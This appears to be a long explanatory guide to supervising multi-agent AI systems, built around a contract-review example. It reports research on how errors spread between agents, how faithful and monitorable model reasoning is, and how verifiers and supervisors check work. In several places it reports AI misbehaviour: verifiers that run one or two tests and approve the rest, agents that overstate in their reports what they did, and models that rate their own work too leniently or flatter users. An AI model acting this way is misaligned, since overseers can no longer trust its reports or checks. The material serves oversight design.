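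A designer can measure the catch rate by planting errors in otherwise correct reports on the 20 contracts that someone has read by hand, then counting how many the coordinator corrects. The designer can also count how many correct entries the coordinator makes wrong.

### How an error spreads from the centre

Executors can also get an error from the coordinator. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work. They counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, the error reached every agent, even in some systems with a reviewer.

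For two frameworks with a central coordinator, they compared an error that starts with the coordinator to one that starts with an executor.

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts with the coordinator | Infection rate, error starts with an executor |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

Their model of the spread works in rounds. An agent that doesn't yet hold the error adopts it in the next round with probability

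1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βsⱼ),

where the product runs over the agents whose output it reads, sⱼ is the chance that agent j holds the error, and β is the chance that reading it from one such agent is enough. An executor that reads only the coordinator adopts the coordinator's error with probability β per round. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.67 for centralised systems, which gives 67% after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. The fitted chance of dropping the error again was zero.

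If β were the same in both directions, an executor's error would soon spread to the coordinator and then to everyone else. The low figures for errors that start with an executor suggest that coordinators adopt what executors report much more slowly than executors adopt what they are told. This makes sense, because a brief tells an executor what to do, while a report only gives the coordinator information. The planted notice probably also spreads more than an ordinary mistake would, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions.

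In the contract review, one executor's error affects only its own ten contracts unless the coordinator passes it on. Suppose an executor wrongly reports that a new master agreement has replaced the old one, and the coordinator includes this in the briefs for the remaining orders. The executors reviewing those orders may then ignore the old agreement, which still sets the orders' notice periods. The coordinator can limit the damage by quoting the source of the claim and marking the claim as unconfirmed.

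It also helps to correct such errors early. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, the system had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. That count necessarily grows with delay, so it shows only that late corrections leave more work to redo, not that they fail more often.

### A lying scout and a lone informed member

A coordinator that discounts unusual reports would stop some errors. It would also throw away some of the most valuable reports, as two experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 illustrate.

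In one experiment, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported part of the truth, and the parts overlapped. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could still identify that scout because its false reports would eventually contradict accurate ones. As the rate of false reports increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on routes held near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

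In the other experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact in favour of the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

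No general level of trust works for both tests, because the report that differs from the others is wrong in the scout test and right in the group test. If the agent accepts a claim only when a second source confirms it, it can ignore the liar, but it also rejects every fact that only one member holds. If it accepts claims more readily, it accepts the lies along with those facts.

Suppose three executors report that a supplier has to give 90 days' notice, and a fourth cites a side letter that reduces this to 30. A majority vote would choose 90 days even if the other three never saw the letter. The fourth executor may also have misread it, so the coordinator should ask for the letter's exact wording and find out which executors had access to it.

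When each executor has its own bundle, nearly every fact comes from a single source, so the coordinator can't rely on agreement between reports to check them. The result for the agent with all the facts suggests that the coordinator should collect evidence from the executors rather than conclusions or votes. But the experiment tested groups without a coordinator, and an executor still has to recognise that a fact is worth reporting.

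### Models that gain from a coordinator and models that lose

In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the same arrangement can help one model and harm another. They gave seven models 1,514 questions whose answers lay in files, databases, documents and web pages. Each model worked either as a single agent or as a team. In a team, a planner without tools divided the question among specialists for files, code, databases and searches, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. The models fell into three groups based on how they behaved alone.

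| Models | Habit when working alone | Change in accuracy with a team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Inspect the data before answering | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without looking at the data | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Search, then often give up | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

Working in a team raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark where the single agent scored 45% or less, and lowered it in 13 of the 17 where it scored higher. This supports Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold better than their own data did. But although GPT-5.5 and Gemini had similar single-agent scores, 21% and 25%, GPT-5.5 gained 35 points and Gemini less than one. This is because Gemini was already looking at the data, whereas GPT-5.5 started to look only when a planner asked it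 for evidence.

The extra computing alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's gain. On three benchmarks, Sourati and colleagues made a single GPT-5.5 agent use as many model calls as the team, which closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent typically ran one action and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out. For GPT-5.4, simply turning on reasoning raised its score on one benchmark from 37% to 72%, a larger gain than the team achieved, at about the same cost.

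The strongest models lost accuracy only on questions that connected a database with documents and web searches. The specialists were divided by type of tool, so these questions had to pass through several of them. On ambiguous questions, the share of runs with stated assumptions also fell, from 23% to 8%, and the two Claude models expressed uncertainty much less often.

The verifier approved 87% of these models' wrong answers. It may have missed a smaller share of all errors, because this figure leaves out answers that it sent back and a specialist then corrected. With Astra, the verifier was instead too strict. It kept rejecting usable evidence until the planner declined to answer, which happened on 15.5% of the questions in one benchmark. The strongest models' scores for carrying out the expected steps still rose by 11 points, so a designer who judged the team by its activity would have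 seen an improvement.

### A report form for one contract

A form for the contract review should therefore preserve wording, doubts and details of the search. Here is one with invented entries.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Contract | No. 114, Harwell Castings |
| Can the supplier leave within 60 days? (yes, no, borderline, cannot tell) | Yes |
| Exact wording and place | Annex B, 4.2: "The Supplier may terminate on thirty (30) days' written notice." |
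| Terms that change it | Clause 12.1 gives 90 days, but under clause 1.3 the annexes prevail |
| Documents read | Main contract, annexes A and B |
| Documents missing or unreadable | Annex C, which clause 9 mentions |
| How you searched, if you found nothing | Not applicable |
| Assumptions and doubts | This copy of annex B has no signature |
| Other threats to the supply after the sale | Clause 15 lets the supplier raise its prices if we change owner |
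| Full record | Saved under contract-114 |

The form includes "cannot tell" as an answer so that an executor with a missing annex doesn't have to guess. It also has a field for terms that change the answer, because a quotation can be accurate but misleading without them. An executor that finds no such terms should write "none found" rather than leave the field blank. It might write this without having searched, and checking the saved record is the only way to find out.

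At roughly 200 tokens each, 200 forms come to 40,000 tokens, four times as much as the short reports but only 2% of the contract text. A program can put the forms into one table without rewording anything and make sure every contract has a row. The coordinator then only has to work on the rows with doubts, missing documents or conflicting terms.

Suppose the table has 31 contracts marked yes, 6 borderline, 3 cannot tell and 160 no. If the coordinator sends the manager only the list of 31, she will assume that the other 169 suppliers have to give more than 60 days' notice, although for nine of them nobody knows yet.

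## Checking the work

The merged table lists 160 of the 200 contracts as having no short-notice clause. For each of these entries, the manager can ask whether it is right, whether the executor worked properly (for example, by opening every annex), and whether that work led to the entry. The last question matters because a model can settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that merely fits it. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

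| Check | Evidence needed | What isolation adds | What isolation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | The product, the criteria and a way to compare them | A checker that hasn't seen the worker's arguments | The reasons behind the criteria |
| The steps | A record of the work | Small pieces of work, each with its own brief and report | The record, unless the system saves it |
| Whether the steps produced the result | A test that changes a step or adds a misleading hint | A limit on what could have influenced each piece | Background that an executor may need to understand its piece |

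An entry can pass one check and fail another. An executor that guesses "no" without opening the annexes will often be right, and one that reads everything carefully can still be wrong if an annex is missing from the folder. The third check matters most for a "no", because the executor's account of its search is evidence for the entry only if the executor based the entry on that search.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

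Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolation makes reasoning more faithful. They compared three ways of answering questions such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

In the first method, the model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one context. The second also uses one context, but the model writes subquestions, such as when The Shins formed, and answers each before writing the next. The third, factored decomposition, works like a coordinator with executors. The model writes the subquestions, and separate instances answer them in new contexts without seeing the original question. The model can insert these answers into later subquestions, and it answers the original question from the full list.

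Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. They tested faithfulness in two ways.

One way researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer is by altering the reasoning. They cut it off after each step and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after a fraction of the reasoning as it does after all of it, the rest probably had little influence. They also had the model insert a mistake into one step, continue from there and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored that step.

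The other method was to add a misleading influence that the model was unlikely to mention. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, "A" was the right answer in every worked example in the prompt, and only questions with a different right answer counted toward the accuracy score. If accuracy falls and the reasoning doesn't mention the influence, the stated reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

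| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

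Accuracy with separate contexts was 4.2 points lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but 2.1 points higher than when the model was given worked examples and no room to reason.

The middle column helps separate the effect of isolation from the effect of writing subquestions. Inserted mistakes changed the answer more often, by 24 points, and subquestions alone account for 19 of those points. Isolation accounts for most of the greater reliance on the full reasoning and all of the resistance to the user's suggestion. Within one context, subquestions made the model easier to mislead. An instance asked only when The Shins formed does not receive the suggestion. However, the suggestion is in the model's context when it writes the subquestions and again when it combines the answers, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points. The methods differ little in the last row, and Radhakrishnan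 and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain there to noise.

The more an answer depends on its steps, the more vulnerable it is to a mistake in one of them. A coordinator that bases its answer on 20 reports will repeat their errors. Even with separate contexts, though, the model often ignored the altered step. By a rough reading, more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should have changed the answer, but only a third of the answers changed.

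Isolation sometimes failed because the model wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without the original question. The model then got no useful answer and repeated the subquestion without adding the missing information. In other cases, the answers supported several of the options, and the model picked one without explaining why.

A lack of context can easily pass for good judgement. In a further test, users introduced themselves and their opinions and then asked a related question. A model with no tendency to flatter them should have disagreed with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, compared with 4.7% when it reasoned step by step. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the model had probably just left the user's views out of its subquestions, and they don't count the result as evidence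 of more faithful reasoning or as a remedy for flattery.

The experiment covers one model from 2023, and nobody can observe a model's true reasoning to check the tests against it. Still, the pattern across several different tests is reasonable evidence that separate contexts reduce hidden influences.

### What readable reasoning shows in newer models

Newer models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, which gives supervisors much more to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which the reasoning of three such models was substantially more faithful than that of comparable models without this training, although that work used only one kind of misleading hint. It also cites a finding that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to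 monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

Readable steps also don't reveal which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model from each point in its reasoning, 50 times per point, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step a after the text s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

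where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about checking for an error. The first didn't change the chance at all, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Fewer than one step in 40 clearly changed the chance by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues then trained models to identify these steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Without this training, even the best model performed far below the limit set by noise in the measurements.

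These results come from small models (up to eight billion parameters) and mostly from mathematics. The measure also doesn't count a necessary calculation if the model would have carried it out anyway. A supervisor can therefore still find a wrong calculation by reading the steps, but it can't conclude that a sensible-looking step is the reason for the answer.

Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral questions, with and without a hint about the answer. At least one reasoning step affected the answer in 58% of responses without the hint but only 15% of those with it, because with the hint the answer was usually fixed from the start. If a coordinator includes its guess in a brief, the executor's answer may therefore be less independent and its reasoning may reveal less.

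The way a model generates text may also affect how easily its reasoning can be checked. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. The researchers found its reasoning about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model's, but they suspect that some of it doesn't appear in the text.

Restarting a model 50 times at each of 300 steps takes 15,000 runs, too many for routine checks. A system with executors allows a version of the test that needs fewer runs, because its work is already divided into separate pieces. The designer can change one report from "no" to "yes", rerun the coordinator and see whether the final list changes. If it doesn't, the coordinator isn't using that report. When a program builds the table from the forms, as in the contract review, the table is certain to reflect them,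 and only the reasoning inside each executor remains in doubt.

### Verifiers that see only the product and the criteria

Many systems check only the result. In a design that Anthropic recommends, an agent finishes its work and then starts a verifier, an executor whose only job is to test that work. The verifier receives the work, the criteria for success and the tools it needs. It can compare a program's output with the requirements without seeing the history of how the program was written. If the work fails, the system adds the verifier's objections to the instructions for the next attempt. In Anthropic's example, the system stops after three attempts.

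Anthropic says that stronger coordinators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly evaluate executors' work themselves. A separate verifier is still useful when the coordinator is weaker, when the check needs special tools, or when the designer wants to be sure the work is checked.

The most significant failure Anthropic reports is that verifiers run one or two tests, see them pass and approve the work without running the rest. If one test in a suite of 20 would fail, a verifier that runs two at random will miss it 90% of the time.

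Anthropic recommends four kinds of instruction to guard against this. The criteria should be concrete, such as running the full test suite and reporting every failure, rather than making sure that the program works. The verifier should cover several scenarios and unusual cases. It should try inputs that ought to fail and confirm that they do. The instructions should also state explicitly that it must run the complete suite before approving anything. For a contract, the instructions could require the verifier to open every annex, look for rights that arise without notice, and confirm that it rejects a planted entry with a false quotation.

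A verifier can also ignore its instructions. The course slides from UT Austin suggest that each agent return a receipt with the commands it ran, its evidence and any open questions. A program can then reject an approval if the full test command is missing from the receipt. Taking the list of commands from the system's log would be safer, since agents' reports often overstate what they did.

A fresh context seems to help even when the verifier and the worker are the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software faults and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. The software's tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones, which is roughly the chance that a working fix gets the higher rating.

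That chance was 99% when the model rated the fix in a new context. It fell to 92% when the model rated the fix later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The ratings of faulty fixes rose most. Allowing more reasoning didn't consistently help. The effect was much weaker for code from another model, so a developer who tests a verifier only on a fixed collection of code could miss the problem.

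The advantage of a fresh context is less clear for finding faults than for rating a finished fix. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them with different amounts of background. The overall score in the table combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A contextual error is one that makes the product unsuitable for its intended setting.

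| What the reviewer had | Overall score | Planted errors found | Contextual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product only | 28.6% | 27.1% | 13% |
| Product and original request | 23.8% | 21.8% | 9% |
| Full history | 27.1% | 28.3% | 18% |
| Full history and a first review | 21.7% | 22.7% | 16% |

Only the advantage over a second review in the same session is statistically reliable. Song originally reported that the product-only reviewer beat all the others, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The reviewers with a fresh context wrote in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected the scores. Every reviewer found less than 30% of the errors, so an approval from any of them would be weak evidence that the work is correct.

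It is probably best not to tell a verifier who did the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship had little effect in their tests, but leaving it out has no downside.

### The fault that needs a reason

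A verifier that gets only the product and the criteria can miss a fault that depends on the reasons for the design. In the contract review, the coordinator groups the files by supplier because some orders take their notice period from a master agreement. If one such order ends up in the wrong bundle, its executor will find no notice period and enter "no". A verifier with the order, the entry and the 60-day rule will confirm the entry, because nothing in the order contradicts it. A verifier that also had the reason for the grouping would look for the master agreement.

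Contextual errors, which may depend on such reasons, were the hardest kind to find in Song's experiment. The reviewer with the full history found slightly more of them than the one with only the product, but Song didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Adding just the original request to the product didn't help.

The coordinator can often restate a reason as a fact or a criterion. For example, "An order may take its notice period from a master agreement" gives the verifier something to look for without implying that the list is right. "We grouped the files by supplier, so the notice periods are complete" contains the same information but also suggests what the verifier should conclude. The verifier can record its findings before reading any reasons that are too long or too persuasive to restate this way.

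### Verifiers that share the worker's model

A new context removes the worker's arguments, but a verifier that runs on the same model still has the same habits. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the problem extends to different models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

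κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For yes-or-no answers from two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation between their errors. For questions with more options, the full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since a more accurate model should have more of its answers accepted and may also resemble a good judge. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from the more accurate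 Llama-3.1-70B.

The models are now old, and the experiment shows a correlation but doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Still, designers have reason to measure the overlap between a verifier and a worker on known cases, as they would for executors that vote.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a verifier contributes. They imagined that the worker keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, and defined

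gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 0.665/(0.665 + 0.12) = 85% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points. A verifier with the worker's blind spots might still accept 95% of the right answers but also accept 80% of the wrong ones. In that case only 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

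In tests with 37 open models on nine benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from a different family. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checks, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. Self-checks do work for some models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with seven billion parameters judged its own answers to science questions well, but a DeepSeek model of similar size did not.

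Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check once completed, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. By the same reasoning, a verifier should help more with the quoted clauses in the contract review than with the entries marked "no".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervisor that ran on the same model as its worker. A Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and in the experiment's second phase it got a manager called Seymour Cash. The manager was supposed to enforce financial discipline, partly because Claudius had been giving too many discounts and free items.

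Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But when Claudius, the worker agent, asked permission to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the manager. Both agents also approved a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic says the manager shared many of the worker's blind spots, and notes that both ran on the same model.

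This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one shop, where many things changed at once. The ratio of eight to one doesn't show how many requests deserved a refusal. The two agents also talked to each other constantly, sometimes all night, so those conversations may have mattered as much as their shared model.

A fixed procedure seems to have helped more than a manager's review. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, and the offers became more realistic. Such a check adds new information, while a manager that reads only the worker's request has little to go on besides its own judgement.

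### How many contracts to read again

The manager can also have someone reread a sample of the contracts. Suppose 10 of the 200 entries are wrong, and a careful reader checks 20 contracts chosen at random. The first wrong entry lies outside the sample with probability 180/200. If it does, the second lies outside with probability 179/199, and so on. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is

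1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66%.

A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. The sample would be clean a third of the time if there were ten errors, and about once in 20 tries even if there were 26. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten errors, the reader has to check 51 contracts.

The manager can improve her odds of finding an error without reading more contracts. If all ten errors are missed clauses, they are among the 160 contracts marked "no", and a sample of 20 from that group has a 75% chance of including at least one. She can check the quotations in the other entries separately, which takes much less time.

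She can also spread the sample over the executors by taking one contract from each of the 20 bundles. If the ten errors are in ten different bundles, this finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, almost the same as a random sample. If one executor never opened its annexes and got all ten of its contracts wrong, the spread sample is certain to include one of them, while a random sample has a 66% chance.

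These figures hold only if the reader recognises every error it sees. In the invented test of independence, a second executor repeated 11 of the first one's 20 errors. If an executor like that rereads the random sample of 20, the chance of finding an error falls from 66% to 37%. A person or a model with different weaknesses would be a better reader, and shouldn't see the original entry before giving an answer.

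On average, a random sample of 20 contains only one of the ten errors, so correcting only the errors in the sample leaves most of them in the list. The reader should find out why an entry is wrong and then check every contract with the same problem. For example, if the executor skipped an annex, someone should reread the rest of that executor's bundle and search the saved records for other annexes that nobody opened.

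## Steering executors while they work

A supervisor who notices after two contracts that an executor is skipping annexes can avoid rereading most of its bundle later. The designer decides in advance how early anyone can step in, and earlier intervention adds delay and requires more attention.

Here are some invented figures for the contract review. Each of the 20 executors takes 60 actions, such as opening or searching a file, and each action takes six seconds. The executors all run at once, so they finish in six minutes. The manager needs ten seconds to approve an action and a minute to approve a brief.

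| Choice | Delay | Manager's attention | When she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | About 200 minutes | 1,200 requests | Before any action |
| Approve the briefs, then run everything | 20 minutes | 20 briefs | Before the start |
| Run one bundle first and wait for it | 6 minutes | One report | Before the other 19 start |
| Run all executors in the background | None | Questions from 20 executors in any order | At any time, if she notices a problem |
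| Pause each executor after 30 actions | The time it takes to review and resume them | 20 partial reports | Halfway through |
| Let only the manager change the plan | Affected work waits for her | Every proposed change | Before the change |
| Let the coordinator change the plan | Very little | None, unless it reports to her | After the change |

### Single actions or whole plans

In stepwise execution, a supervisor sees the result of each action before allowing the executor to take the next. In batch execution, the supervisor approves a whole plan and the executor carries it out. Batch execution suits reading, because a bad plan wastes only six minutes and some tokens. The coordinator could approve each action instead of the manager, but its context would then fill with the details of 1,200 actions, which isolation is meant to prevent.

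Some actions need individual approval because nobody can undo them. If an executor may email suppliers to ask for missing annexes, one careless message could reveal the sale. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework that Google DeepMind researchers propose without experiments, makes reversibility the main criterion. The system can automatically reassign a reversible subtask that fails, but it should stop at once or call a person if the failed subtask is irreversible and critical. The paper also warns of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start to approve them out of habit. The manager would therefore do better to check every email but let the executor read without approval.

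Companies have often supervised agents more closely than this. According to a late-2025 study cited in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Background work and corrections

Claude Code runs executors in the background by default. When an executor needs permission for an action, the request appears in the user's main session, and the user can refuse it without stopping the executor. But Anthropic notes that a permission granted for the rest of the session applies to all of it, including the coordinator. A user who gets tired of one executor's requests can therefore remove that check for every executor.

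The coordinator can send corrections to a running executor, which treats them as ordinary instructions. The user can also write to the executor directly, but an executor in the middle of a response reads the message only after finishing that response. If the user stops an executor, the coordinator can't restart it just by sending a message.

An executor may still fail to act on a correction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models 60% of the way through tasks on websites, for instance by adding a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 then completed 91 of 165 tasks (55%), compared with 22 tasks when it never received the requirement. The other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption, so a supervisor has little reason to keep waiting if a correction has had no effect by then.

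These were single agents. None of the comparison runs had the full instructions from the start, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the interruption and how much from the tasks. But the interruptions did little harm, since for each model only one to five tasks succeeded without the added requirement and failed with it.

A correction such as the change from 60 to 90 days also has to cover finished work. If an executor has already read four contracts, the coordinator needs to tell it to recheck them.

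### Limits on tools, turns and spending

Fixed limits work without anyone watching the executor. In Claude Code, a developer can cap the number of turns an executor takes. When the executor reaches the cap, it returns output marked as partial, and the coordinator can resume the executor.

Limits can also be weaker than they look. An executor without editing tools can still change files if it is allowed to run commands. By default, Claude Code runs at most 20 executors at once, which limits how fast a session spends money, but it sets no limit on how many executors the session starts in total.

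### What an executor with a narrow brief misses

Suppose one folder contains drafts, and the signed contracts are somewhere else. An executor asked for notice periods may extract them accurately from the drafts. It has followed its instructions, but the plan depended on the contracts being signed, and the executor wasn't told that.

In research on organisations, the "zone of indifference" is the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a model's zone includes nearly everything that doesn't violate its safety rules, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. Models may also be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent.

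Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports the same from its own projects. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that agents follow even bad instructions. Agents told to implement the specifications for a web browser spent time on features that hardly anyone uses.

Users complain more often about agents that stray from instructions than about agents that follow them too rigidly. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 13.0% of reported failures involve an agent that violated explicit instructions, 11.5% involve one that departed from the expected course, and only 0.5% involve one that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Users may overlook this last failure because the result looks like what they asked for. The agents in these complaints also probably knew more about their tasks than an executor with a narrow brief does. Still, designers have reason to worry about disobedience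 as well as excessive obedience.

### A rule for stopping and reporting

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief specify when the executor should stop and report uncertainty. An executor that hasn't seen the plan can do little with "Stop if the plan no longer fits", so the coordinator has to turn the plan's assumptions into signs the executor can recognise in its own files.

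*ScopeAct* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate phone apps. A reasoning agent gives a second agent one subgoal at a time, with a condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed". The second agent chooses the actions. When it signals that it has finished or can't continue, control returns to the reasoning agent.

For the contracts, the coordinator could add this rule to each brief:

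> Stop and report at once if:
>
> - any of the files are drafts or belong to another company;
> - you read in a document that another agreement has replaced one of your contracts, and you can't find that agreement;
> - three or more contracts depend on documents you can't find or read;
> - you need to do anything except open and search files in this folder;
> - you have taken 100 actions and haven't finished.
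>
> Name the condition, quote the passage or give the file name, list the contracts you have finished, and say what you need to continue. Don't try to fix the problem yourself. If only one or two documents are missing, note this and go on.

The coordinator should also check whether other bundles have the same problem, warn the executors working on them, and resume the executor that stopped. It can correct a wrong folder itself, but the manager should decide whether anyone contacts a supplier. If every stop went to her, a rule with loose conditions would soon give her alarm fatigue.

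A coordinator may not deal with a problem even when an executor reports it. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinator sends an executor to the World Bank's website for a growth figure, but the site blocks automated visitors. Instructing executors to report such failures brought only limited gains, because the coordinator also has to use the information.

Some problems are visible only across bundles. If six executors each lack the same master agreement, none of them has reason to stop. The executors could save each form to a shared folder as they finish a contract, so that a program can count the missing documents while the work continues.

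### Resuming an executor or starting a new one

After an executor stops, the coordinator can resume it with its history or give the work to a new one. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) compared these options on 423 programming problems. Each problem required a program and a proof that it meets its specification, written in Lean, a language with computer-checkable proofs. A GPT-5.4 coordinator gave each problem to one executor for up to ten turns. If that executor failed, the coordinator either resumed it or started a new one, to which it gave only advice. The coordinator and its executors could make a total of 50 model calls per problem.

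In a revised version, new executors usually received an earlier executor's history along with the advice. The table shows the results of the second attempt.

| | New, advice only | Resumed | New, with history (revised version) | Resumed (revised version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 95 | 62 | 100 | 70 |
| Solved | 17.9% | 38.7% | 18.0% | 48.6% |
| Average turns | 7.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Average searches for known results | 15.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
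| Average attempts submitted | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The solve rates overstate the benefit of resuming executors, because the coordinator tended to resume those that were already close to a proof. The difference in behaviour is more informative. Executors given only advice spent most of their effort searching for results that an earlier executor had probably already found.

Inherited history halved the searches but did not change the new executors' solve rate on the second attempt. The system as a whole improved from 81.8% to 88.2%, perhaps because shorter attempts left more of the budget for later ones. In the revised version, Yao also advised the coordinator to build on earlier work, so inheritance may not account for the whole gain. A single uninterrupted agent solved 95.0% with the same number of calls. Its advantage was largest on the hardest group of problems, at 87.1% against 72.6%.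 Yao attributes this advantage to the fact that every decision by the coordinator can interrupt work that needs many attempts at one approach.

Resuming executors didn't help in every design. In another of Yao's systems, several executors worked on each problem, each for only five turns and with about one submitted attempt. When Yao let the coordinator resume them, the system solved slightly fewer problems, 281 instead of 287. The resumed executors used over 90% of their tool calls for searching, possibly because they looked up other executors' results that the coordinator had already listed in its advice.

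Fresh starts may also help. On the hardest problems, the single agent had solved 20 of 62 after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests the agent may have stuck with its first strategy before finding a better one, but didn't test this.

A coordinator should therefore usually resume an executor whose approach is sound, for instance one that stopped because of a missing file. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a similar rule in its instructions to coordinators. If the approach is wrong, the coordinator should start a new executor and give it the useful evidence, such as quotations and failed searches, but not the previous executor's conclusions.

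This matters more for contracts than for proofs. Lean rejects a false proof, so an inherited mistake only wastes time. Contracts have no equivalent check, so a resumed executor may put its earlier misreading of a clause in the table.

### Monitoring, authority and responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process. They recommend process monitoring, which uses more resources, for work that is long or critical, or where the method matters. A supervisor can ask an executor for its status directly or watch for changes in a shared folder. Watching the folder disturbs the executor less but gives less precise information.

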